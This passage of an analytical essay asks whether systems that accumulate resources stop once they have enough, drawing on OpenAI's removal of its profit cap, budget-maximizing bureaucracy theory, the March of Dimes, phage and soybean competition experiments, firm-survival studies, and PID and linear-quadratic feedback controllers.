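In December 2024, OpenAI announced in *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve to Advance Our Mission* that it wanted to replace its structure. It again needed more money than it had imagined, and investors putting in such large sums wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, disclosed the following spring that its planned investment of up to $40 billion could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of 2025.

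In a letter to employees in May 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave another reason for removing the profit cap. He wrote that the capped-profit structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but that there were now many AGI companies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) This is a reasonable argument that an enormous profit for one firm had become less likely, but a weaker one for removing the cap, because investors lose nothing to a cap that profits never reach.

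OpenAI completed the change in October 2025 and described it in *Built to Benefit Everyone*. It became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It has ordinary shares with no cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of them, worth around $130 billion at the time, and Microsoft held about 27%. The foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

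Whether the foundation gained or lost depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Let K be the total that investors and employees could have received under their caps, and V the total that the company pays out over its life. Leaving aside the warrant and any other special terms, the nonprofit would have received V − K under the old arrangement, or nothing if V was smaller than K. Under the new one it receives 0.26V. The two are equal when

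V − K = 0.26V, so V = K/0.74, or about 1.35K.

OpenAI hasn't published K, but suppose it was $1 trillion. If the company pays out $1 trillion in all, the foundation gets $260 billion instead of nothing. If it pays out $10 trillion, the foundation gets $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion. The foundation gave up most of its claim on the very large profits the cap was meant to capture, in exchange for a share of more ordinary ones.

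OpenAI's removal of its profit cap is a poor test of how lifting a limit affects a company's drive to grow. The company was losing money throughout, so the cap had never restricted its profits. It had also begun expanding before the restructuring removed the cap. Nine months earlier, in January 2025, it announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres with partners.

OpenAI's cap on investors' returns is evidence about whether such a limit lasts. OpenAI needed money from the investors it capped, so they could make their funding conditional on the cap's removal. The nonprofit had the formal power to refuse, but Altman sat on its board, and refusing might have meant falling behind competitors. OpenAI removed the cap six and a half years after introducing it, before any investor had come near reaching it.

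OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the company and can still appoint and remove its directors. The plan of December 2024 would have ended that control, but OpenAI reversed this part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states and could have gone to court. The attorneys general did allow OpenAI to remove its cap on investors' returns.

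## Public agencies and charities: budget tests and case histories

A government agency has no shareholders to demand its spare cash. *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (Niskanen, 1968) is an early statement of Niskanen's theory that officials seek the largest budget they can get. It lists what a senior official might care about, including salary, reputation, power, patronage and the ability to make changes. Niskanen argues that a larger budget helps with all of them, so even officials who care little about money and a great deal about the public interest would ask for more, which is an example of instrumental convergence.

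### How officials could get too much

In Niskanen's model, an agency gets its money from a sponsor, such as a legislature or a town council. The sponsor knows how much it values the agency's work but not what the work costs. The head of the agency offers a whole programme for a single sum, and the sponsor can only accept or reject the offer because nobody else provides the service.

Suppose a parks department can build playgrounds for $55,000 each. The town values the first at $100,000, the second at $90,000, and so on down to $10,000 for the tenth and nothing for the eleventh.

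| Playgrounds | Total value to the town | Total cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $400,000 | $275,000 | $125,000 |
| 8 | $520,000 | $440,000 | $80,000 |
| 10 | $550,000 | $550,000 | $0 |
| 11 | $550,000 | $605,000 | −$55,000 |

The town should stop at five, because the sixth is worth only $50,000. But if the choice is between ten playgrounds and none, the council loses nothing by agreeing to ten. The last five cost $275,000 and are worth $150,000, and this $125,000 loss cancels the town's gain from the first five. In Niskanen's own example, where costs rise with output, a competitive industry would produce 100 units for 10,000, while the agency produces about 167 units and gets a budget of 19,444.

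Now suppose that a playground costs only $30,000. Ten would cost $300,000, but the town would still pay $550,000 rather than go without. The officials ask for $550,000 and find ways to spend the other $250,000. Niskanen warns that an analyst who looks for this waste should expect no help from them. The officials stop at ten playgrounds because the town has no use for an eleventh, though they would take a larger budget if anyone offered it.

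### Whether they have the power, or the appetite

The overproduction depends on the take-it-or-leave-it offer. Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, describes a defence that works even for a council that knows nothing about costs. The council can pay, for every playground, only what the last one is worth to the town. Officials who propose ten then get $10,000 for each, or $100,000 in all, far less than the ten would cost. If each playground costs $55,000, they can afford to build at most five, which is the efficient number. If each costs $30,000, the largest budget they can get is $300,000, for five or six, and they have no reason to build a seventh although it would be worth more than it costs. Officials who seek the largest budget can therefore produce too much or too little, depending on how that budget is set.

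The agency's budget also depends on what happens if the council rejects its proposal. In a model by Romer and Rosenthal that Conybeare discusses, voters choose between the agency's proposal and a fallback level of spending. If rejection would leave the town with two playgrounds, for a net gain of $80,000, the officials can get eight, which leaves the town no worse off than with two, but not nine. If the fallback is five playgrounds, they can't get more than five. When the US Congress fails to agree on a new budget in time, it often continues funding at about the previous year's level, so its fallback is much better than no funding.

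In 1981 the economist Thomas McGuire tested the theory by looking at how demand for public services responds to their price. If a service gets 10% more expensive and the sponsor buys only 5% less of it, the sponsor's total spending rises by about 4.5%. Officials who wanted the largest possible budget, and had the power to get it, would therefore keep letting the price rise until a further 10% increase would reduce the amount bought by at least 10%. Conybeare reports that McGuire found three studies with 19 estimates of this response, and only six were that strong, so officials seem to have been passing up a larger budget for most of the services.

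This counts against the theory as a whole, but not necessarily against its claim about what officials want. Most of the estimates came from local government, and McGuire suggested that local sponsors know more and have more power over budgets than federal sponsors do. A parks director may want a bigger budget but be held back by an attentive council. Niskanen offered some evidence that power matters, since some merged agencies got larger budgets than they would have had separately.

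*Altruism, accountability, and transparency* (Burke, 2006), a study of the heads of American state agencies, concludes that most tests have shown the theory to have limited validity. Dolan's finding that senior federal officials want less spending than the public in most areas is consistent with this conclusion. Bendor and Moe (1985), in *An Adaptive Model of Bureaucratic Politics*, note that researchers had not agreed on what motivates officials. In their computer model, an agency can value any mixture of a bigger budget, money it can spend without producing anything, a policy goal, and being left alone by legislators.

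### Better work instead of more money

The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy also assumes that officials are self-interested, but he expects them to care more about the kind of work they do than about the size of their budgets. In the theory he began to set out in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (Dunleavy 1985), senior officials have the most influence over an agency's budget but often the least to gain from increasing it. Much of the extra money goes to contractors, benefit claimants or new junior posts, while senior officials have to lobby for it and then worry about a bigger organization. They would rather work on interesting policy questions in a small group close to ministers and leave the prisons and benefit offices to somebody else, which Dunleavy calls bureau-shaping.

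Suppose a department spends $9.5 billion of its $10 billion budget on pensions, $400 million on local offices and $100 million on policy staff at headquarters. If it hands the pensions and local offices to a separate agency, its budget falls by 99%. An official in Niskanen's model would fight this, but one in Dunleavy's might propose it. The government still spends $10 billion, so officials who accept smaller budgets don't necessarily reduce public spending.

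Britain did something like this from 1988, when it began moving the delivery of services from ministries into separate agencies. By the late 1990s, these agencies employed around three-quarters of the civil service. The outcome looks like what Dunleavy predicted, but Margaret Thatcher's government wanted the reform for its own reasons. To attribute the reform to bureau-shaping, we would need evidence that senior officials pushed for it or at least steered it.

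James Q. Wilson, another political scientist, thought that agency heads care most about autonomy, meaning control over their work without interference from rivals and critics. In *The Investigators*, his 1978 book on the FBI and narcotics agents, he puts "the desire for autonomy" ahead of large budgets and new powers, as quoted in the New York Sun. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), he advises executives to avoid tasks that are far from their agency's core work or that will make enemies. Wilson also rejects the idea that agencies consistently maximize any single shared quantity, as davekasten points out in a review on the forum LessWrong.

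Wilson's best-known case is the FBI under J. Edgar Hoover, who ran it until his death in 1972. Hoover didn't want responsibility for drug cases, although they would have brought more agents and money. According to the Kirkus review of *The Investigators*, Wilson attributed such choices partly to Hoover's wish to keep his agents away from temptation. Drug dealers carry a lot of cash, and a few bribed agents could have ruined the bureau's reputation. The FBI also had a long record of preferring "gangster" cases to white-collar crime and crime syndicates. In 1982, the attorney general gave the FBI joint responsibility for drug enforcement.

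Hoover's refusal shows that an agency head can turn down resources, but not that he had enough of them. The money came with a risky task, so the refusal fits the explanation that a system stops acquiring resources when the drawbacks of having more outweigh the benefits. A reputation for honesty also helps an agency get money later, and the FBI grew many times larger under Hoover. Offering him the same money for work he already liked would have better tested whether he wanted more.

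### Money that expires

The law limits what agencies can keep, whatever their officials want. In the United States, an agency can legally spend only money that Congress has appropriated, and only for the purposes Congress has named. Fees that an agency collects usually go to the Treasury, and auditors check where the money went. Much of an agency's operating money is available for only one fiscal year, and the agency can't save what is left for new commitments the next year. Wilson thought such rules explain much of what people dislike about agencies. According to the Office of Justice Programs summary of his 1989 book, agencies are inflexible and inefficient because of the political system around them rather than the officials who run them.

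An agency whose funding expires after one year can't let spare cash pile up for years, as a company like Nvidia can. But this limit gives officials no reason to spend less during the year, so measuring only what the agency owns at the end of it would make the agency look far more restrained than it is.

Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending*, examined how federal contracting changes as the year-end budget deadline approaches. Spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. That week accounted for nearly 9% of the year's contract spending, compared with about 2% if agencies had spread it evenly. Information technology projects that agencies paid for at the end of the year also had substantially lower quality ratings.

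Suppose an official has $1 million left in the last week of September. A hurried project would give the agency something worth $300,000. If she returns the money, the agency gets nothing, and the legislature may conclude that it needed less all along and cut next year's budget. So she buys the hurried project, even though taxpayers lose $700,000 of value. The ban on carrying money over stops her from hoarding it, but also removes her main reason to be thrifty. If she could save the money for a better project in the spring, she might do that instead.

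The year-end rush to spend is better evidence of the deadline's effect than of officials' greed. A careful manager may hold back money all year in case a roof collapses or a computer system fails. If neither happens, she reaches September with a reserve she has to spend or lose, even if she never wanted a larger budget.

The Justice Department provides something close to a removal test because it has special authority to move some unspent money into a fund for later technology projects. Liebman and Mahoney's study found a smaller year-end rush in the department's technology spending and no year-end drop in quality. However, the department may differ from others in ways unrelated to the fund. Mohr and Kearney (2021), who review experiments in public budgeting, describe a stronger design in which election monitors went to polling places chosen as if at random, and researchers compared fraud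 at places with and without them. The equivalent here would be to let randomly chosen agencies keep their savings and see whether they spent less or only built up larger reserves.

### After polio

Public agencies seldom finish their work, because needs such as road repair recur, but some charities do. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, and its March of Dimes campaigns collected small donations from tens of millions of Americans. The foundation funded Jonas Salk's vaccine, which a field trial showed to be safe and effective in April 1955.

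Basil O'Connor, president of the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, had been preparing for the end of its original mission since 1951, when Salk began his work on the polio vaccine. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) recounts that O'Connor compared himself to the head of General Motors learning that his car would soon be obsolete. He hired Melvin Glasser, a colleague from the Red Cross, to be "in charge of worrying" about the foundation's future. Glasser commissioned surveys of volunteers and the public, which suggested that people would support the foundation in other work, and drew up 28 criteria for judging proposals. In July 1958 O'Connor announced a broader programme that added arthritis, birth defects and other conditions, and called the organization a "flexible force" for whatever health problems came next.

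The people in charge therefore kept going after the original goal was essentially met. Some of the evidence suggests self-preservation. One essential criterion was that the new disease should threaten people of every region and class, because that would suit the foundation's way of raising money. The planners turned down geriatrics, which Glasser considered a huge public health problem, partly because they thought it wouldn't interest the local chapters. But the foundation also had 3,100 chapters, trained staff and a successful research programme, and O'Connor argued that it would be a "criminal disservice" to throw them away. Someone who cared only about children's health might have agreed. O'Connor also gave up the arthritis programme in 1964, once another charity was ready to lead that work, which suggests that a larger organization wasn't his only aim.

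The donors were easier to satisfy, and contributions fell for ten years after the vaccine, from a peak of more than $64 million in 1954. By 1959 the chapters in half of the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients. In 1960 O'Connor ended the foundation's long-standing policy of paying for that care. Contributions didn't rise again until 1965, after the foundation had concentrated on birth defects, and didn't return to the 1954 figure until the 1980s. By 2007 the organization, now called the March of Dimes Foundation, had revenues of more than $244 million, but prices had risen nearly eightfold since 1954, so this was worth about half as much as the 1954 peak.

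Baghdady and Maddock think the public found the 1958 programme too vague, and that a clear mission brought donors back. This is plausible, but the foundation also expanded its public education and began training its volunteers at about the same time, and it had spent several years paying off its debts. Or perhaps the public just needed ten years to stop thinking of it as the polio foundation. With only one charity, we can't tell which of these brought donors back.

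The March of Dimes kept widening its goal afterwards. According to its own history, research on birth defects led staff to the health of pregnant women and then to premature birth, which the organization formally added to its mission statement in 2005. Each step was reasonable because the new problem was connected to the last one. A charity with an achievable goal can take on a much larger one this way without anybody deciding that it should grow without limit.

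The March of Dimes shows that an organization can outlive its original purpose, but not how often this happens. Baghdady and Maddock say that no major health charity had previously planned such a change of mission, so the case was unusual. Charities that finish their work and close also leave nobody to maintain an archive or commission a history, so we should expect to hear about them less.

### Foundations that set a closing date

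A foundation with a large endowment doesn't depend on the public's interest and can in principle last forever, but some founders choose to close theirs. Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune in duty-free shops, had his Atlantic Philanthropies give away about $8 billion and close in 2020. According to Fortune, foundations that plan to spend everything are becoming more popular.

The largest foundation that plans to close is the Gates Foundation, which Bill and Melinda Gates founded in 2000. *The road to 2045* (2026) confirms that the foundation will spend an additional $200 billion and close by 31 December 2045. That sum is about twice what it spent in its first 25 years.

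A foundation that sets a closing date gives up future resources to use more now. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion and earns 5% a year after inflation. It can spend $50 million a year forever, or about $80 million a year for 20 years and then close. If it stays open, it will have spent more in total by its 33rd year than if it had closed, and the gap will keep growing. Closing would therefore be a mistake if only the total amount given away mattered, regardless of when. It makes sense if a dollar does more good today, for example because a disease is cheaper to eliminate before it spreads, or if the founder doesn't trust future trustees to spend the money well.

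A foundation that plans to close can still have ambitious goals. The Gates Foundation wants to end preventable deaths of mothers and children, rid the next generation of deadly infectious diseases, and help hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. It will close on its chosen date whether or not it has met these goals, and it acknowledges that child deaths almost certainly rose in 2025, for the first time this century.

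The closing date also depends on the people who set it. The foundation's original charter had it closing several decades after its founders' deaths. In May 2025 Gates announced the earlier date. He said he was determined that nobody would say "he died rich", and that he didn't want to hold on to resources that could help people now.

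## Competition experiments: whether restrained systems survive

The Gates Foundation can give its money away without a greedier foundation taking its place, but most organisms and firms have rivals that could replace them if they hold back. If two kinds of system live on the same resource and one stops early, the other takes what is left and uses it to grow or multiply, so it is more common the next time they compete. A variant that grows only 1% faster per generation goes from one in a million to half the population in about 1,400 generations, or about a month for bacteria that divide every half hour. If this argument is right, the restrained systems we see are either disappearing or less restrained than they look.

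### Growth one level up

A population's consumption is the number of its members times what each one takes. Suppose every gull in a colony eats five fish a day and leaves the rest, and the colony grows by 10% a year. After 50 years, no gull eats more than before, but the colony eats 117 times as many fish. The same can happen with firms. If 100 firms never expand, but their owners invest profits in new firms so that the number of firms grows by 2.5% a year, there will be 344 firms after 50 years.

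Stopping when full can even help a lineage grow. Once a gull has eaten enough, it will have more descendants if it gives the next fish to a chick than if it eats the fish itself. A lineage of gulls that stop eating at the right point should therefore outgrow one whose gulls never stop. So we can't use the well-fed wolves and lions in Jeschke's records to answer the objection, because we would expect to find them even if selection always favoured the fastest-growing lineage.

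Better evidence that restrained systems can survive would be a lineage that uses a shared resource slowly and doesn't lose to a competitor that uses it faster. Testing this takes many generations, so biologists have mostly done it with phages, viruses that infect bacteria.

### Viruses that use up their hosts

Kerr and colleagues (2006) studied T4, a phage that multiplies inside the bacterium *E. coli* and then bursts it. They spread bacteria and phages over a large network of small, separate populations and regularly moved samples between them. In some runs they moved samples only to neighbouring populations, and in others they could move them to any population in the network.

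Two kinds of phage evolved, which the researchers called prudent and rapacious. Rapacious phages displaced prudent ones when the two shared bacteria, but prudent phages were more productive alone. Prudent phages dominated when movement was local, and rapacious ones evolved when it was unrestricted.

An invented example shows how movement could decide the outcome. Suppose that a population of only prudent phages produces 100 million of them, while a population of only rapacious phages produces 40 million, because they kill the bacteria too soon. A mixed population produces 36 million rapacious phages and 4 million prudent ones. If every population is mixed, rapacious phages outnumber prudent ones nine to one. But if each kind starts out in the same number of populations, prudent phages produce more in total as long as fewer than about 65% of each kind's populations are mixed. Local movement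 keeps mixing low because a phage's neighbours are mostly its relatives.

*The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of theory and experiments, describes a related effect called self-shading, in which a highly virulent parasite soon surrounds itself with hosts that are already infected. If it can't travel far, it has almost no healthy hosts left to infect, while a milder parasite still has some nearby.

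*Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens*, a follow-up study, found that mutations in a single gene, *rI*, were enough to make T4 phages more competitive but less productive. Phages with a working *rI* can delay bursting a cell when other phages attack it, and they produce more new phages in the meantime. So the prudent phage doesn't do much less harm to the bacterium it occupies. Bashey (2007) makes a similar point about the original experiment, where the restrained phages infected fewer hosts, but each infected host fared no better.

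*Challenges in predicting the evolutionary maintenance of a phage transgene* explains that the prudent phages eventually produce more phages because they let the bacteria become numerous before exploiting them. Restraint and higher output also evolved together in an experiment without separate populations. According to *Fitness benefits of low infectivity in a spatially structured population of bacteriophages*, phages kept on agar plates for 550 generations evolved to attach to bacteria more slowly. They drifted further before infecting a cell, so they cleared larger patches of bacteria and produced more phages per unit of area.

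These results show that the fastest consumer doesn't always win, but they are consistent with selection favouring growth, because restraint survived where it let the lineage produce more. They may overstate how easily restraint survives outside the laboratory. *Metapopulation heterogeneities in host mobility, productivity, and immunocompetency always increase virulence* found, in a mathematical model, that more virulent, and so less restrained, pathogens are favoured when some host populations are more mobile or productive than others, as they usually are in nature.

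### A virus that depends on its host's offspring

Bull, Molineux and Rice (1991) set up an experiment in which overexploiting the host harmed the virus more directly. They used a phage that lives inside *E. coli* without killing it but slows the cell's growth. When they let the phage spread only from an infected cell to that cell's offspring, milder forms took over.

A phage that cannot infect new cells can multiply only as fast as its host does. Suppose a host divides every 30 minutes with a mild phage and every 40 minutes with a harsher one. After ten hours, one cell with the mild phage has about a million descendants, and one with the harsher phage has about 33,000. If the phage could also infect new cells, a harsher form might make up for its host's slower growth by releasing more copies.

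### Plants that share soil

The same problem occurs in root growth within a single plant's lifetime. In *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition*, Gersani, Brown and colleagues (2001) grew soybeans either alone in a pot or in pairs that shared twice as much soil and nutrients, so each plant had the same resources on average. The plants that shared soil grew 85% more root mass, but those grown alone produced 30% more seed by weight. The plants grown alone had more pods per plant (8.70 against 7.66), more seeds per pod (1.87 against 1.72) and slightly heavier seeds.

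The "tragedy of the commons" in the title is the ecologist Garrett Hardin's name for what happens when herders share a pasture: each herder gains from adding an animal, but all of them share the damage to the grass. Adding a root in shared soil is similar. When a plant has the soil to itself, a new root is useful only if it takes up nutrients that the plant's other roots would have missed. In shared soil, the new root also takes nutrients that the neighbour would have got.

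Suppose x units of root in one pot's worth of soil take up nutrients worth 20√x, and growing each unit uses resources worth 1. Plants that share soil divide the nutrients in proportion to their roots.

| Situation | Roots per plant | Value of nutrients | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant with its own pot | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Sharing plant that expands first | 150 | 268 | 118 |
| Its neighbour, before responding | 100 | 179 | 79 |
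| Each sharing plant, once neither can gain by changing | 225 | 300 | 75 |

The plant that expands its roots first gains 18, and its neighbour loses 21. Once both have responded, each has more than twice the roots of a plant with soil to itself, but is worse off. A plant that kept to 100 units of root while its neighbour expanded would do even worse.

Critics suspected that the pots had caused the result. A plant that shared a pot could spread its roots through twice as much soil, and plants may grow fewer roots in a cramped space whether or not they have a neighbour. Semchenko, Hutchings and John (2007), in *Challenging the tragedy of the commons in root competition*, tested this with pairs of oat plants. They separated some pairs with plastic and some with mesh, and let the rest share the pot freely. They also added activated carbon to some pots to absorb the chemicals that roots release.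 The oats did equally well with and without root competition, and the chemicals held back root growth in the divided pots. However, where carbon removed this effect, the plants in divided pots did better than those competing for soil, so competition may still have been harmful.

*Root tragedy of the commons* (2022) defends the original design, in which the soil per plant was the same in both treatments. It argues that the plant with its own pot is meant to show how many roots a given amount of soil can usefully support. Giving sharing plants extra nutrients to replace what their neighbours took, as some critics had wanted, would remove the cause of the extra roots. The article also cites a later experiment in which soybeans didn't respond to a neighbour behind a mesh that let chemicals through. This suggests that soybeans don't need to detect a rival. Each plant adjusts its roots to what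 they take up, and a neighbour changes that uptake by depleting the soil.

The seed counts favour the defence, because cramped plants would be unlikely to yield more unless the sharing plants were wasting resources on roots. But Murphy and Dudley found that soybeans with root neighbours grew more without devoting less to reproduction. So there is stronger evidence that plants grow more next to a neighbour than that they produce fewer seeds as a result.

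### Who bears the loss

In all these cases, the outcome depends on where the damage from overuse falls. Let g be what a system gains by taking more, L the total loss this causes, and s the share of the loss that falls on the system itself or on close relatives that behave the same way. Taking more pays when

g > sL.

If overuse gains a system 10 units of resources and destroys 30, it benefits the system if it bears a quarter of the loss (7.5) but not if it bears half (15). A plant with its own pot bears the whole loss, as does a phage that can spread only through its host's offspring. A phage that can travel anywhere escapes most of it. Sanctions that some plants impose on their partners have an effect similar to bearing more of the loss, because they increase what a greedy partner loses.

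The same reasoning applies when the restrained system provides a benefit instead of avoiding damage. *Evolutionary principles and synthetic biology* describes a phage engineered to make an enzyme that helps phages get through the coating of certain bacteria. It outgrew an ordinary phage when the two were in separate flasks but lost when they shared one, because the enzyme drifted freely and helped its competitor too.

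Overusers may displace everyone else before the loss arrives, even if they eventually bear all of it, because selection doesn't respond to future losses.

### Cancer

Cancer is an example of a loss that comes too late. Most cells in an animal's body divide only when the body needs more of them, and many die when the body signals them to. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes cancer as a breakdown of this cooperation. Mutations disable the controls on division and death, and the cells stop doing their normal work. They make the body grow new blood vessels towards them, which bring them more than their share of oxygen and food, and they destroy surrounding tissue.

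Cancer is close to a removal test. When the controls on cells fail, the cells take more, so the controls had been holding them back. Almost all cancers eventually die with their host, as Capp, Thomas and colleagues (2023) note in *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells*. The exceptions are a few that spread between animals, such as the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils. But before the host dies, the cancer cells may outgrow their neighbours for years.

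Bodies have nevertheless remained common for hundreds of millions of years, because selection also acts between them. An animal that dies young of cancer leaves fewer offspring, and each of its offspring normally starts from a single cell, without the parent's tumour. Selection has therefore favoured animals that control cancer better. Aktipis and colleagues report that elephants and whales get less cancer than expected from their number of cells, and that more than 380 post-mortem examinations of naked mole rats had found no malignant tumours. Across more than 9,000 examinations of various animals, the rate was 2.8% in mammals and 1.9% in birds.

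Greedy cells can also harm a tumour. Capp and colleagues describe cancer cells that help each other, for example by releasing substances that make blood vessels grow. Other cancer cells can use these substances without making any, and these cells may even drive the whole cancer to extinction.

### Whether markets remove restrained firms

Economists have their own version of the selection objection. Competition should favor firms that pursue profit over firms that pass it up, so the survivors will eventually behave as if they were maximizing profit, whatever their owners want. Milton Friedman made this argument famous in 1953.

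Three years earlier, Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had set out a weaker version. Firms that lose money disappear, and firms that make any profit survive. Survival depends on how a firm compares with its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". A baker who could make a profit of $90,000 but is content with $60,000 will stay in business unless rivals push prices down until she makes a loss.

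Alchian also warns that survival may be due to luck. Suppose that two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the players are even again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A family firm that has stayed small for a century may likewise have survived by chance.

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, argue that maximizing profit can cause a firm to fail. They measure profit by what a firm pays its investors, with early payments counting for more than later ones. In their model, each extra dollar of capital earns less than the last, so a profit-maximizing firm keeps capital up to a certain level and pays out the rest. Eventually a run of losses wipes out that limited reserve. A firm that pays out less can keep building its reserve and has some chance of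 surviving forever.

A simplified example shows how much a larger reserve can improve a firm's chance of survival. Suppose each year has a one-in-five chance of being bad, and any good year refills the reserve. A firm that can survive two bad years in a row but not three has a 47% chance of failing within a century, compared with about 0.5% for a firm that can survive five but not six.

This result undermines the claim that competition leaves only profit maximizers, but the firm that fails is the one that stops accumulating. The result supports accumulating for safety, at least where a firm can't raise new money after a bad run. It doesn't imply that a firm with an ample reserve has to keep expanding its business.

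### What company records show

If markets strongly favoured firms that make the most money, profitable firms would grow much faster than others. Coad (2007), in *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"*, followed 9,721 French manufacturers from 1996 to 2002. Higher past profits led to faster growth in sales and employment, but slower growth in value added, which is roughly a firm's sales minus what it spends on materials and services from other firms.

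*Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) reviews this and later work and reports that the effect on sales was small. In studies of manufacturers in several countries, profitability accounted for only about 5% of the variation in growth. In the paper's own data, which cover the first eight years of American firms founded in 2004, profitability had a negligible effect on growth and no significant effect on survival.

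Productivity, meaning output per worker, matters somewhat more, accounting for 15 to 20% of the variation in growth according to the same review. But *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) found only a weak link between productivity and growth among 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada* (Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich, 2025) found that the link reversed among the most productive firms, with investment in buildings and equipment growing fastest at firms of middling productivity.

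Markets do remove some firms. Bellone, Musso and Quéré (2008), in *Market Selection Along the Firm Life Cycle*, found that French manufacturers that closed had low profits and productivity. Young firms faced the harshest selection, while mature firms failed only if they did badly for a long time. This is close to Alchian's view that a firm has to be good enough to avoid losses.

Growing as fast as possible doesn't seem to be a reliable way to win either. Cyrine Ben-Hafaïedh and Anaïs Hamelin analyzed data from 2011 to 2019 on more than 650,000 firms in 28 European countries. According to the Queensland University of Technology's *Is "Grow Your Business Fast at All Cost" a Sound Strategy?*, profitable firms that grew slowly were much more likely to end up with both high profits and high growth than fast-growing firms with low profits. The fast-growing firms more often ended up with neither.

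None of these studies recorded whether owners wanted to expand, so restraint may be partly responsible for the weak link between profit and growth, even if that weak link also helps restrained firms survive. The averages could also hide a few industries, such as social networks, where a firm that grows slowly loses nearly all its customers to a larger one.

### From microbes to markets

We can learn little from the phage experiments about how quickly a market would remove restrained firms. A firm that grew 1% a year faster than the rest would need about 1,400 years to go from a millionth of the market to half of it. Technology, laws and owners would change many times before then. Phages also pass on their genes almost unchanged, while a greedy firm may become cautious when the founder's heir takes over, and a cautious firm can copy a greedy one within a year.

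Even phages may evolve much more slowly in a diverse community. In *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of massive, parallel bacteriophage outbreaks in compost communities*, researchers kept phages in closed containers of compost with many other microbes. They followed one phage for 40 weeks and detected no evolution in it, despite huge outbreaks. New variants did spread when they let phages move between communities. A market has thousands of products and changing customers, so it is probably more like these compost communities than like an experiment with one phage and one bacterium.

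The condition about who bears the loss carries over better, because it doesn't depend on genes. A fishing company has little reason to leave fish for next year if it shares a bay with fifty others, but good reason if it has sole rights. People, unlike phages, can also change this condition on purpose. A government can sell fishing rights, tax pollution or impose the same safety rules on every AI developer, so that a firm that holds back doesn't simply leave more for its rivals.

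## Engineered controllers: what the design of feedback systems shows

Governments can change the point at which a company stops accumulating resources by changing the rules around it, while engineers can build the stopping point into a machine. Engineers also know why the machine stops because they wrote the rule, and they can delete part of that rule to see what changes.

A controller adjusts one thing, such as a heater's power, to keep another, such as room temperature, near a set point. It measures the result and uses that measurement to choose its next action. Engineers call this feedback. The simplest kind is on-off control. According to the University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control*, almost all domestic thermostats work this way. The heater runs at full power below the set point and switches off above it, with a small gap between the two switching temperatures to prevent it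 from rapidly turning on and off.

### A heater approaching its set point

On-off control makes the temperature swing, because full power is too much when the room is nearly warm enough. Proportional control reduces the power as the error (the set point minus the temperature) gets smaller.

Suppose a room starts at 10°C, the same as outside, and the set point is 20°C. Every ten minutes the room loses a tenth of its difference from the outside temperature, and the heater adds 0.4 degrees for each degree the room is below the set point.

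| Minutes | Temperature (°C) | Error | Heat added in the next ten minutes | Heat lost in the next ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 14 | 6 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 17 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Eventually | 18 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The heater's output falls as the error falls, and at 18°C it only just replaces the heat that escapes, so the room never reaches 20°C. A stronger response would leave a smaller error. In an example from *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020), multiplying the error by 1, 2 or 5 leaves 50%, 33% or 17% of the initial error uncorrected. But stronger responses also make the system oscillate, and at a multiplier of 8 it becomes unstable.

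The usual solution is to add two more terms. If e is the error and u the controller's output, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) law is

u(t) = k_p e(t) + k_i ∫ e(τ) dτ + k_d de/dt,

where the integral runs from the start to the present and the three k's are constants that the engineer chooses. The first term is the proportional response. The integral term adds up past errors, so while the room stays 2 degrees too cold, the sum grows and the heater gets more power. At 20°C the sum stops growing, and it alone supplies the 1 degree per ten minutes that the room needs to stay there. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, and cuts the power if the room is warming so quickly that it would overshoot.

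Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used this law. Engineers discard designs that run away, so the survey is not evidence that optimizing systems in general tend to be restrained.

A set point also limits only the temperature, not the fuel the heater burns to maintain it. Keeping a room at 20°C takes three times as much heat when it is −10°C outside as when it is 10°C, and the heater must supply that heat for as long as the cold lasts.

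### Putting a price on effort

A PID controller with an integral term will use whatever power it takes to remove the last tenth of a degree of error. Engineers who don't want this can penalize effort directly. The standard method is the linear-quadratic regulator, which chooses actions to minimize

J = Σ (q e_t² + r u_t²),

where q is the penalty on error and r the penalty on effort. (With several quantities to control, q and r become matrices.) As Lall, in *Linear quadratic regulator*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, points out, any action at all then adds to the cost.

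Suppose q = 1 and r = 25 for the same room. Keeping it at 20°C takes 1 degree of heat every ten minutes, and each degree cooler reduces that by 0.1 degrees.

| Temperature held | Penalty for error | Penalty for heating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 19°C | 1 | 20.25 | 21.25 |
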